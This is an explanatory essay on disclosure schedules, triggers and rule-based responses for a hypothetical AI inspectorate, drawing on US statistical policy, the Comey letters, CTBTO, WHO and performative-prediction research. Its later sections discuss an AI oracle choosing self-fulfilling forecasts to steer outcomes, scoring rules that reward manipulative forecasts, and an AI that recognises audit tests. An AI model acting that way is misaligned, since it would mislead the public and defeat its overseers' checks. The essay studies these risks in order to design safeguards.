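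An agency could still meet every date on its calendar while publishing old data. To prevent this, OMB tells agencies to release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. The short interval also leaves less time for a leak. Agencies are to label first estimates as preliminary and publish routine revisions in later scheduled reports, rather than hold figures back in pursuit of too much accuracy. The same approach would stop the inspectorate from using "one more laboratory test" as a reason to wait.

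The directive also restricts content a little. An agency that plans to change its methods for a monthly or quarterly series must announce the change at least three reports ahead, which makes it hard to switch methods in response to a figure it dislikes.

The rules on early access are less strict. The president receives the figures through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are available. Agencies may also let others see them under secure conditions, but no more than 30 minutes before release if the access is under embargo. The president can therefore regularly prepare a response before political rivals see the figures. If the inspectorate copied this arrangement, it would notify some governments before others. A neutral version would give every party to the treaty the same advance notice or no notice.

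### Keeping officials quiet

The directive also separates the release of data from political comment on it, an issue that led to open conflict in 1971. At the time, officials of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the jobs and inflation figures, explained the monthly unemployment rate to reporters in person. One of them, Harold Goldstein, described a fall in unemployment less favorably than the Secretary of Labor had. The Nixon administration ended the briefings, and the bureau later moved Goldstein to other work. A fixed publication schedule could not have settled the dispute, which was about what the number meant.

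Under the 1985 text, executive branch employees could not comment publicly on a figure until at least one hour after its release, except for agency staff chosen by the agency's head to give technical explanations. During that hour, the public had the figure and the statisticians' explanation of it without the government's interpretation.

In 2019, OMB asked for views on shortening or abolishing the delay. All sixteen relevant replies supported keeping some delay, according to OMB's later notice in the Federal Register. OMB (2023) then proposed a thirty-minute delay, arguing that people now receive and discuss news differently than they did in 1985. It expected "a more robust discussion" if officials could join in sooner.

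The American Statistical Association's *Comment on Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same change in technology. It argued that the full hour matters more when news spreads faster, because people can confuse officials' comments with the data sooner. The association also warned that officials with less time to prepare would want the figures earlier, and that wider circulation inside the government would make leaks more likely. It added that if the public came to doubt the agencies' independence, fewer people would answer their surveys.

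The American Economic Association's *Response to OMB's Request for Comments* (2023) reported that economists generally agreed some delay is essential but disagreed on whether thirty minutes is enough. Some thought that anyone following the figures in the first hour already knows the difference between a statistical agency and the White House. Others feared loosening the rule while distrust of government was rising, and the committee pointed out that an unexpectedly strong jobs report for May 2020 had led people on social media to suspect interference. The committee asked OMB to study how people read and share the figures on release mornings, and to resubmit the proposal if the evidence supported it.

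OMB adopted the shorter delay anyway. *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) replaced "one hour" with "thirty minutes", effective 19 February 2024, and changed nothing else. Neither side had measured the effect of the delay, so there is little basis for preferring either number. The argument for having some fixed interval is stronger. A similar rule for the inspectorate would have to bind its spokespeople and, if the treaty allowed it, the ministers of member states, who would otherwise be explaining the finding within minutes.

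### What has gone wrong since 2024

On 15 May 2024, a contractor at the BLS began moving inflation and earnings files at 7:58 in the morning, two minutes before a safeguard against automatic copying was due to start. New software bypassed the firewall, and the figures were online at 7:59, 31 minutes early. Visitors from 72 internet service providers accessed them. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (June 2026) attributed the error to weak safeguards and inadequate testing.

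The same report describes a late release on 21 August 2024, when a preliminary revision of the jobs count was due at 10:00 but did not reach the website until 10:34. In the meantime, staff gave the numbers to people who called or emailed, because an informal policy let them discuss a figure once its release time had passed. The BLS has since blocked the copying of files to its public server before 8:30 and told staff to wait for an "all clear" before they talk to anyone.

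Neither error looks political. *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision* (Swirsky, Arora and colleagues, 2024) attributed both to human error, and noted that the bureau had found no dishonest motive and had gone more than ten years without a reportable release incident. The schedule was sound, but the bureau failed to follow it. Because the times were fixed, anyone could see the failures, such as the early release of the May figures.

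A third lapse showed that the release calendar covered the figures but not private answers to experts' questions about them. In January and February 2024, a BLS employee emailed unpublished and partly inaccurate explanations of the inflation figures to groups of up to 50 people at banks, investment firms and trading companies, whom the employee called "super users". The inspector general found no evidence that the emails had given them an advantage. An inspectorate that published on a fixed schedule but answered diplomats' questions privately between releases would have the same gap, and it would be more serious if the answers revealed how sure the inspectorate was.

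The jobs report for July 2025 was weaker than expected and lowered the figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs. In August, President Trump fired the labour statistics commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that the report was "rigged", according to Fox Business' *Labor Department inspector general announces audit of BLS data collection challenges*. The report had come out on schedule, but a fixed schedule can help only against accusations about timing, and Trump's was about content. The bureau continued to publish unwelcome figures. In September, it announced that employers had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had previously estimated, as Fortune (2025) reported. But future commissioners now know that they can be fired over a bad number, and a fixed schedule does not protect them from that.

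The schedule broke down in the autumn of 2025, when federal funding lapsed and much of the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November. The BLS did not publish the September jobs report, due on 3 October, until 20 November. It never published an unemployment rate for October, because nobody had carried out the survey. It did recall staff to produce the September inflation figure, which the government needed to adjust pensions. The cause lay outside the directive, but the episode showed that whoever can cut off an agency's money can also stop its scheduled publications, a risk the directive does not address. The inspectorate gets its money from the governments it inspects, so it would need funds committed for at least as long as its schedule runs.

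In August 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau and the agency that measures gross domestic product, weakened a separate protection. Its scientific integrity policy had required that findings not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", but a revision dated 19 August removed that language, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). A day earlier, the Census Bureau had issued an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens, from a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials of the first Trump administration. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, said publishing it "exemplifies inappropriate influence".

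The revision did not change Directive No. 3, and a separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to produce impartial data. But a report about voting isn't an economic indicator, so the directive did not control when the report was published. A schedule therefore has to cover everything the authority publishes, except for any urgent findings the rules allow it to release between dates. If the inspectorate reported every first Monday but could also issue special reports whenever it liked, it would keep most of the discretion the schedule was meant to remove.

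### The election case under a monthly schedule

Under a monthly schedule, the inspectorate has to issue its notice four days before the vote, so it can no longer wait until afterwards. The political effect is probably close to that of publishing immediately.

The authority also can no longer justify a delay by citing further testing. If a test takes ten days, the authority reports an 80 percent probability in Monday's notice, marked as preliminary, and gives the test result in the next notice.

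The schedule needs a cut-off for findings as well as a publication date. If each notice covers everything the inspectorate had assessed by the previous Friday, the laboratory appears in the notice before the election. If each notice covers only the previous calendar month, a finding made on the second day of the new month waits for the next notice, and voters learn of it after the election. Either cut-off works as long as the inspectorate fixes it in advance. If the cut-off is unstated, the inspectorate can choose between the two after seeing the finding.

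A fixed schedule can't determine whether 80 percent is enough to name a laboratory, whether the notice should mention that the work began six years ago under the opposition, or whether the finding comes first or on page nine.

### Planning around a known date

A public calendar lets other people prepare. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models how companies behave when they know that public news about their market is coming. A manager wants to keep the share price high and may hold private information, but investors don't know whether she does. Before the public news arrives, she holds back even moderately good information because the news might raise the price further, which creates a period of silence before the date. If the news is bad, managers whose own information now looks good by comparison release it immediately,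 so bad announcements come in clusters.

Governments could time their actions around the inspectorate's Monday notices in the same way. One with a minor breach might wait for the notice, then confess if another country looked much worse. A ministry that expected criticism could also make many other announcements that day, since deHaan and colleagues found that attention to each company falls when many report at once. A prime minister who can choose the election date could set it just before a notice. A laboratory could also schedule forbidden work around the publication dates.

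Hiding the dates would not remove these drawbacks fairly, because the inspectorate and anyone it leaked a date to would still know when it was going to publish. A public calendar lets every party plan for the notice without knowing what it will contain. That is less distorting than a date known only to a few, although a government with ministries and a press office will make better use of the warning than a small party can.

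A fixed schedule may also favour someone by accident. American federal elections take place on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so a notice published every first Monday would come out the day before each one. Nobody would have time to check it, and a mistaken finding against a government laboratory would do damage before anyone could correct it. In a country that votes on the last Sunday of a month, the same schedule would give voters about three weeks to check the notice.

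A quiet period before elections would not solve this, although many countries have one. According to Gratton and colleagues, more than a third of the world's countries ban campaigning, or even any mention of a candidate's name, for a day or more before they vote. If the inspectorate suspended its notices for ten days before each election, the laboratory finding would come out after the vote, and the centre party would have a 45 percent chance of leading the government a year later, instead of 15 percent if the inspectorate published at once. A quiet period would also regularly shield governments that run forbidden laboratories from new findings when voters could act on them.

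Publishing weekly would reduce the problem more. No finding would then wait more than about seven days after the cut-off, so moving the schedule from Monday to Thursday would seldom shift a finding from one side of an election to the other. Weekly publication would also leave the inspectorate less time to check each finding. Alternatively, the inspectorate could draw the dates by lot several years ahead. Some notices would still come out just before an election, but nobody could have chosen which ones.

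## Mandatory disclosure triggers and rule-based responses

A schedule sets when the inspectorate publishes, but someone still has to decide whether to include a laboratory with an 80 percent probability of breach in the notice. A disclosure trigger settles that in advance, and a rule-based response specifies what the authority does next.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies a quantity to measure, a threshold, a deadline, a recipient and the wording of the disclosure. If the rule leaves any of these open, the authority regains some discretion. The table shows a hypothetical rule for the inspectorate.

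| Part | The inspectorate's rule | What it could do if this part were open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Probability that a site is breaking the ban, calculated by a published method | Switch to whichever measure gives a convenient answer |
| Threshold | 75 percent | Treat 80 percent as enough in one country and too little in another |
| Deadline | The next monthly notice, or 24 hours if a test has found the pathogen outside the laboratory | Wait until after a vote |
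| Recipient | The public and all parties to the treaty, at the same moment | Warn one government first |
| Wording | A standard sentence giving the site, the probability and the date of the evidence | Soften or sharpen the finding |

Officials work hard on wording when they are free to choose it. In July 2016, FBI director James Comey announced that he would recommend no charges against Hillary Clinton over her private email server. *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, compares drafts of his statement. The first draft called her handling of classified information "grossly negligent", which echoes a criminal statute, and the final version called it "extremely careless". An early draft said it was "reasonably likely" that hostile actors had got into her email, and a later one said "possible". The inspector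 general found no evidence that bias had shaped the statement, but voters still heard a milder verdict than the first draft would have given them. A rule requiring the AI inspectorate to print "80 percent" in a standard sentence would prevent this kind of revision.

### Who bears the errors

Any threshold will produce mistakes. Suppose that 10 of the world's 1,000 relevant laboratories are breaking the ban, and that the inspectorate's detector flags 95 percent of violators and 2 percent of innocent laboratories. On average, it flags 9.5 violators and 19.8 innocent laboratories. Only 32 percent of its alerts are right, because innocent laboratories outnumber violators by 99 to 1. If the inspectorate demands stronger evidence, it might catch only 80 percent of violators but flag just 0.2 percent of innocent laboratories.

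| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violators flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Violators missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Innocent laboratories flagged | 19.8 | 2 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 32% | 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged laboratory is a violator | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The strict threshold spares about 18 innocent laboratories but misses 1.5 more violators, so it is better only if missing a violator is less than about 12 times as bad as accusing an innocent laboratory. A false accusation harms a laboratory's staff and its government, while a missed violator endangers everyone its pathogen could reach. No measurement can determine how to weigh these harms, so people have to choose the ratio, and they may choose it with a particular audience in mind.

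A threshold on probability involves the same judgement. Let A be the harm done by publishing a false finding and M the harm done by withholding a true one. If the probability of a breach is p, publishing does less expected harm than withholding when (1 − p) · A < p · M, or p > A / (A + M). A threshold of 75 percent treats publishing a false finding as three times as harmful as withholding a true one. For engineered pathogens, many people would reverse that ratio, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. The inspectorate could ease the conflict between these harms by inspecting a site at 25 percent and naming it publicly at 75 percent.

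The reliability of an alert also depends on how common violations are. In a region where only 1 laboratory in 1,000 breaks the ban, the strict detector would produce 0.8 true alerts for every 2 false ones, so an alert would be right 29 percent of the time. If the trigger uses the detector's raw reading, every laboratory faces the same test, but most notices about law-abiding regions will be wrong. If it uses the probability of a violation, notices are equally reliable everywhere, but the inspectorate must first estimate how common violations are in each country. A higher estimate allows it to name that country's laboratories on weaker evidence. An authority that wanted to hurt a government could therefore raise the estimate slightly, and the notice would not show it. To prevent this, the rule should fix every country's estimate on the same date, well before the evidence comes in.

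### What silence means

When an authority can choose whether to disclose, its silence may mean that it has found nothing or that it is holding something back. If everyone knows what triggers disclosure and trusts the authority to comply, they can infer from its silence that the evidence has not met the condition.

In the detector example, a laboratory picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being a violator. If the inspectorate publishes every alert from the strict detector, the chance falls to 0.2 percent for a laboratory it has not named. If it published only a random half of its alerts, the chance would fall only to 0.6 percent, and outsiders could not calculate that figure without knowing how often the inspectorate withheld alerts.

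A laboratory's absence from the notice doesn't show that it is complying. Laboratories at 74 percent and 1 percent are both left out, and a reader who doesn't know the threshold may think equally well of them. A violator who knows the threshold can also try to stay just below it.

### Bulletins that leave the verdict to others

The monitoring system for nuclear tests shows how far a body can automate its findings. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The treaty's protocol, as printed by CTBTO (2023), requires the organization's data centre to process the readings routinely, by automatic methods and human analysis, and to list every event it locates, with the uncertainties. The centre then applies standard criteria to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear.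 One criterion compares surface waves with waves through the Earth's interior, because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose interior waves are equally strong. The centre's bulletin gives a number for how well each event meets the criteria.

The protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states, which have open and equal access to the data. A state can also ask the centre to apply that state's own screening criteria, and the results count as the state's product. This arrangement gives the centre little opportunity to time a verdict for political reasons, but it passes that opportunity to governments, which can choose when to accuse each other.

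In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Journalists asked the CTBTO what it had recorded. On 6 February, CTBTO (2026) replied that its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date. On 17 February, an American official gave the exact time of the alleged test and put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The same day, CTBTO (2026) disclosed in a second statement that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. An outside expert told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak,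 came from a single station and might have been natural.

Because the 500-tonne threshold was public, readers could treat the absence of an earlier alarm as good evidence that no large test had taken place, but as almost no evidence about whether a small one had.

The organisation's two statements are consistent, but only the second mentions the small events. Nothing suggests a political motive for this, but someone had to decide how much to include in each reply, and the standard bulletins don't cover that decision. An inspectorate with a strict disclosure trigger would have the same gap if its press office could answer questions as it chose. To close the gap, it would need to give a single fixed answer, the same for a laboratory at 1 percent as for one at 74 percent. If it disclosed its readings to anyone who asked, people could ask about every laboratory and learn all the probabilities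 below the threshold.

### The letter of 28 October 2016

Comey's letter to Congress about newly found Clinton emails shows how an official decides whether to disclose information when there is no mandatory trigger. The evidence about his reasons is unusually good because the inspector general interviewed more than 100 witnesses, including Comey.

On 26 September 2016, in an unrelated case, the FBI obtained a laptop belonging to Anthony Weiner, the husband of a Clinton aide. Within hours, an agent noticed that it held more than 300,000 emails, and he or she soon found some between the aide and Clinton. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on Various Actions* concludes that by 29 September the bureau knew virtually every fact it later cited to justify searching the laptop. But the investigators and the bureau's leaders took no action on it from 4 October until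 the week of 24 October, by which time prosecutors in New York had raised concerns about the delay. Comey wrote to Congress on 28 October, 11 days before the presidential election. He wrote again on 6 November to say the emails had not changed the FBI's conclusions.

Before sending the first letter, Comey felt obliged to correct his testimony that the investigation was closed. He and his advisers also discussed the risk of a leak, the bureau's reputation and the effect on the election. They assumed that Clinton would win, and Comey feared that people would see her as an illegitimate president if they first learned of the emails after voting.

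The inspector general found no evidence that political preferences influenced James Comey's October 2016 letter to Congress about the Clinton email investigation. He attributed the letter to Comey's concern that silence would damage the FBI and his ability to lead it, and to Comey's expectation that Clinton would win and be seen as illegitimate if the public learned of the new emails only after the election. If that account is right, Comey sent the letter partly for its political effect, which shows that an official can have political intent without trying to help either side.

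Comey described his choice as one between two doors, marked "speak" and "conceal". The inspector general called this a false dichotomy and said the real choice was whether to follow the department's policy and practice. Silence probably looked like concealment to Comey because he had already spoken, and a single voluntary disclosure can change the meaning of every later silence on the same subject. The FBI seldom comments on its investigations, so people normally learn nothing from its silence. After Comey had announced that the case was closed, however, silence implied that it still was.

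The practice he was supposed to follow was also vague. The department had a written policy against commenting on current investigations, but it allowed exceptions, including for matters that had already received substantial publicity. Officials spoke of a "60-day rule" against public steps shortly before an election, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not find it in any written policy. Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told investigators that even 90 days before a vote she would hold off on an action that had a significant chance of affecting it, unless there was a reason to act at once. Her aide Matt Axelrod said there was no "magic" number of days.

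Yates's version would suit the inspectorate badly because it requires an official to forecast the political effect of a disclosure before deciding whether to make it. The department had considered writing down the 60-day rule but rejected the idea as unworkable. In its 2016 memorandum, it instead told staff never to choose the timing of investigative steps or charges "for the purpose of affecting any election". This wording prohibits political intent but sets no cutoff date, so outsiders can check compliance only by working out what the official was thinking.

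A disclosure rule could have required the FBI to inform Congress within ten days of finding new emails from an account at issue in a case it had publicly closed. Counting from 29 September, the letter would have gone out by 9 October, 30 days before the vote. The FBI's review took about six days once it had a warrant, so it could have finished long before election day. A rule against any comment before charges would have prevented the letter altogether. Either rule might have changed the result. Richard Holden, one of the economists who modelled the timing of scandals, suggests in UNSW's *Vital Signs* that Clinton might have won if the announcement had come a few weeks earlier. But nobody would have chosen the letter's date with her legitimacy in mind.

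The rule would also have to define when the ten days begin. Comey thought he had first heard about the laptop in early October, but he said the information "didn't index" with him. If the deadline runs from when the director grasps the importance of the evidence, the director can start it at almost any time. For an AI authority, the natural starting point is when the evidence enters a record the authority can't alter.

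### Emergency declarations and incident reports

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines a mandatory trigger with a discretionary verdict. The trigger binds governments. Under the International Health Regulations, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a government must assess disease outbreaks and similar events with a flow chart called the decision instrument. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if an event meets at least two of four criteria:

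- The public health impact is serious.
- The event is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk of international spread.
- There is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade.

Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza require notification in any case.

The Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations require the Director-General to consider the affected state's information, the decision instrument, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks. But they assign no weights to these factors, so the same information could support either decision. Under amendments that WHO lists as current since 19 September 2025, the Director-General also decides whether such an emergency is a "pandemic emergency".

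Silence from WHO is also hard to interpret. Unless the government that sent a notification agrees, WHO generally cannot share it with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few other conditions. Confidentiality may make governments more willing to report, but it means the public can't infer from WHO's silence that no government has raised an alarm.

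The inspectorate should not copy the criterion on travel and trade. To apply it, a government has to predict how other countries will react, and one of the guiding questions is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. Publicity can therefore bring an event closer to the threshold. This makes sense for WHO, whose regulations aim to prevent both disease and unnecessary interference with travel and trade. A similar criterion in the inspectorate's trigger would make disclosure depend partly on political reactions.

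Some laws on AI incidents also set triggers with deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The office already runs a confidential reporting portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the public cannot infer from silence that nothing has happened. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents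 "without undue delay", which does not specify a number of days.

### Fixing the response in advance

Suppose the inspectorate publishes its standard sentence about the laboratory on Monday, four days before the vote. If it can choose its next step, it could send forty inspectors that afternoon, with television crews waiting at the gate, or write to the government and ask for an explanation by the end of the month. The notice is the same either way, but voters will judge from the reaction how seriously to take it. The inspectorate can foresee this, so it could use its reaction to send the political message that the rule had removed from its words. A rule-based response prevents this by making the published finding determine the size, timing and publicity of the reaction.

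"An inspection within ten days" is not precise enough, because it would let the inspectorate choose whether to arrive before or after the vote. Announcing a fixed day would remove that choice but help the laboratory hide its work. If the inspectorate had to draw the day by lot, under outside supervision, the visit could remain a surprise without the inspectorate choosing the date.

The test-ban treaty limits the response but does not determine it. According to CTBTO, an inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and last no more than 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 days. The team may have no more than 40 people on the ground at once, except during drilling, and none may come from the requesting state or the inspected state. A bulletin does not automatically trigger an inspection, which must be requested and approved. The Director-General also chooses the team's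 size and members within the limits. No inspections can take place under the treaty until it enters into force, which requires nine more states to ratify it.

The end of a response also needs a rule, because lifting a restriction just before a vote can help a government as much as imposing one can hurt it. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months, although the Director-General can extend them. The inspectorate's measures could lapse on a fixed date unless the probability of breach was still above a stated level. If the inspectorate uses the strict detector, about one in five of its notices will be wrong, so the rule must also require corrections that are as plainly worded and as prominent as the original finding.

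These rules would bind only the inspectorate. A rival government could still respond to a routine notice by recalling its ambassador, unless the treaty also restricted what member states may do.

### Words that need judgement

Triggers leave some discretion to whoever interprets words such as "serious" and "credible". WHO's instrument narrows that discretion by counting an event's impact as serious if the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population, if the event could have a high public health impact, or if the country needs outside help. It also gives examples, such as cases among health staff. But "large" and "high" still need interpretation, and the examples are not binding.

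Numerical thresholds don't remove the difficulty either. A threshold of 75 percent is exact, but the inspectorate compares it with an estimate that depends on many smaller judgements about which records to trust and how much weight to give them.

The objection is correct, but triggers are still useful because they limit the inspectorate's discretion. Suppose the inspectorate could honestly report any estimate within three percentage points of its best one. If the threshold is 75 percent, it can choose whether the trigger is met only when its best estimate is between 72 and 78 percent. The laboratory in the election case, at 80 percent, is outside that range. Without a trigger, the inspectorate could have justified either publishing or waiting.

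A slight political preference can still decide borderline cases, and combining several vague criteria creates more of them. Under a rule like WHO's, an assessor who wants to report an event needs only two favourable answers out of four, and can look for them where the evidence is most ambiguous.

The inspectorate could narrow the range further by having a separate system assess the evidence without knowing the country or the date, although shipping records might reveal both. It could also publish rulings on a few hundred invented cases before any real one arose, and bind itself to follow them. California's law takes a weaker approach, requiring an incident report to include the reasons the incident qualifies, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Written reasons help a reviewer, but a capable AI system could write convincing reasons for either conclusion.

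One advantage of an AI authority over human officials is that auditors can make it judge the same case afresh thousands of times with a single name changed. If its judgement of whether the case is "serious" changes when they swap the governing party for the opposition, they have found a bias that an interview would not have revealed. However, the system might recognise the test, and some cases will remain doubtful even to an honest assessor. For those cases, the rule can fix the answer in advance, for example by treating the condition as met whenever independent assessors disagree. The inspectorate would then no longer have to decide doubtful cases, but it would accuse more innocent laboratories.

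## When a published forecast changes what it forecasts

The rules described so far govern findings about past events, such as whether a laboratory broke the ban. Publishing such a finding can't change whether it is true. Publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true, because people who read it may act on it. Several different forecasts may each come true if published, or none may, so the rule "always publish your true forecast" may not determine which forecast an authority should publish.

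### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it, and a self-defeating one fails for the same reason. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 (King and Mertens, 2023, *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*). The classic case is a bank run, in which depositors hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can defeat itself if it persuades a government to impose social distancing. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that it is often hard to know which effect a warning will have.

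King and Mertens add that a forecast can change either the thing it describes or only the measurement of that thing. If software predicts a lot of crime in one district, the police may send more patrols there and record more crime even if the residents behave as before. Similarly, if the inspectorate inspects a country more often because it expects violations there, it will record more of them and raise its estimate of how common they are. The disclosure trigger may rely on that estimate, so this problem can affect even findings about the past.

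Mistakes in self-fulfilling forecasts are also easy to miss, because nobody has a reason to look for errors in a forecast that came true. Readers therefore can't conclude from an excellent track record that an authority is only observing events.

### The theorems of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people's reactions could falsify them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon the same year in a paper on how polls affect elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two such effects. Voters may shift towards the party that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or towards one that is behind (the underdog effect). If a pollster finds 52 percent support for a party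 and publishes that figure, the bandwagon effect might raise its support to 56 percent. The question was whether the pollster could have published a different figure that turned out to be right.

Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result after people have read it. The forecast is self-consistent if R(P) = P, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted. Both papers proved that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

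The proof is short for a single percentage. The result, R(P), can't be lower than P when P is 0 or higher than P when P is 100. So as P goes from 0 to 100, R(P) − P starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because it changes without jumps, it must equal zero somewhere. Both papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

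The theorems don't include a method for finding the right figure. Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. A government imposes distancing if the published probability of a surge is above 50 percent, and not otherwise. The surge always comes unless there is distancing, which always prevents it. Any forecast of 50 percent or less therefore makes the surge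 certain, and any higher forecast makes it impossible, so an authority required to publish a correct forecast could not comply.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can avoid this problem by randomising. An efficient procedure can find calibrated forecasts however people react, meaning roughly that events forecast at near 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between publishing 50 percent and 51 percent. A surge would follow every forecast of 50 percent and no forecast of 51 percent, so surges would occur about half the time, much as the forecasts implied, but the coin toss would determine whether each one happened. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

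### Three true forecasts

Suppose the treaty requires the inspectorate to forecast each year what share of member states will leave the ban. Governments watch the forecast closely because none wants to be bound by a ban that its rivals have abandoned. As a made-up example, 10 percent of states leave if the published forecast is below 40 percent, and 90 percent leave if it is above 60 percent. Between those points the share rises in a straight line, R(P) = 4P − 150, where P is the published forecast and R(P) is the share that leaves, both in percent.

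| Published forecast | Share of states that then leave |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that the ban will collapse would each be correct once published. The ban will probably survive if the inspectorate publishes the lowest and collapse if it publishes the highest. A disclosure rule should give one statement for each combination of evidence and date, but "publish your true forecast" gives three here, so the inspectorate has to choose. If it publishes 10 percent because it wants the ban to survive, it acts with political intent without lying. An auditor who compares the forecast with the outcome will find that they match.

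The middle forecast is correct, but a small error in it would cause a larger change in how many states leave. If the inspectorate publishes 51 percent instead of 50, 54 percent of states leave. If it publishes 54, 66 percent leave, and if it publishes 66, 90 percent leave. The other two forecasts are much less sensitive to error. For example, 10 percent of states leave whether the inspectorate publishes 10 percent or 35.

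Several answers are possible because these governments imitate one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. Among hermits, a higher forecast lowers the result, so R slopes downwards and can equal P only once. The problem of choosing among answers is therefore most serious where people follow each other, as in bank runs and collapsing treaties.

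AI researchers know this problem from work on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein consider a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Ideally, the oracle would choose whichever forecast is better for humanity, but then it would need a correct idea of what is good. People hoped to avoid that requirement by building a system that only answers questions.

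### Why rewarding accuracy does not settle the choice

Designers might hope to avoid the choice by rewarding the system only for accuracy. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. One example penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

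If we treat the inspectorate's number as the probability that any given state leaves, the expected penalty for a self-consistent forecast is P × (1 − P), which is 0.09 at 10 percent, 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. The penalty rules out the middle forecast but is the same whether the ban survives or collapses. If a collapse drove out 95 percent of states instead of 90, its penalty would fall to about 0.05, and the system would do best by forecasting collapse, simply because collapse had become easier to predict.

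A scoring rule may reward a forecast that is not self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which any misreport lowers the expected score) there are cases in which exactly one self-consistent forecast exists and another forecast scores better. Suppose a state's probability of leaving is 15 percent plus half of whatever the inspectorate forecasts. The only self-consistent forecast is 30 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the inspectorate forecasts zero, the true probability is 15 percent and the expected squared error is 0.15. The zero forecast is wrong, but it scores better because it makes the outcome much more predictable.

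Such errors were common in the researchers' simulations. In 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, where the maximum possible is about 1.4. For questions with only two outcomes, the researchers could design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. But these rules make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and where several self-consistent forecasts exist, they still favour the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, the researchers proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate.

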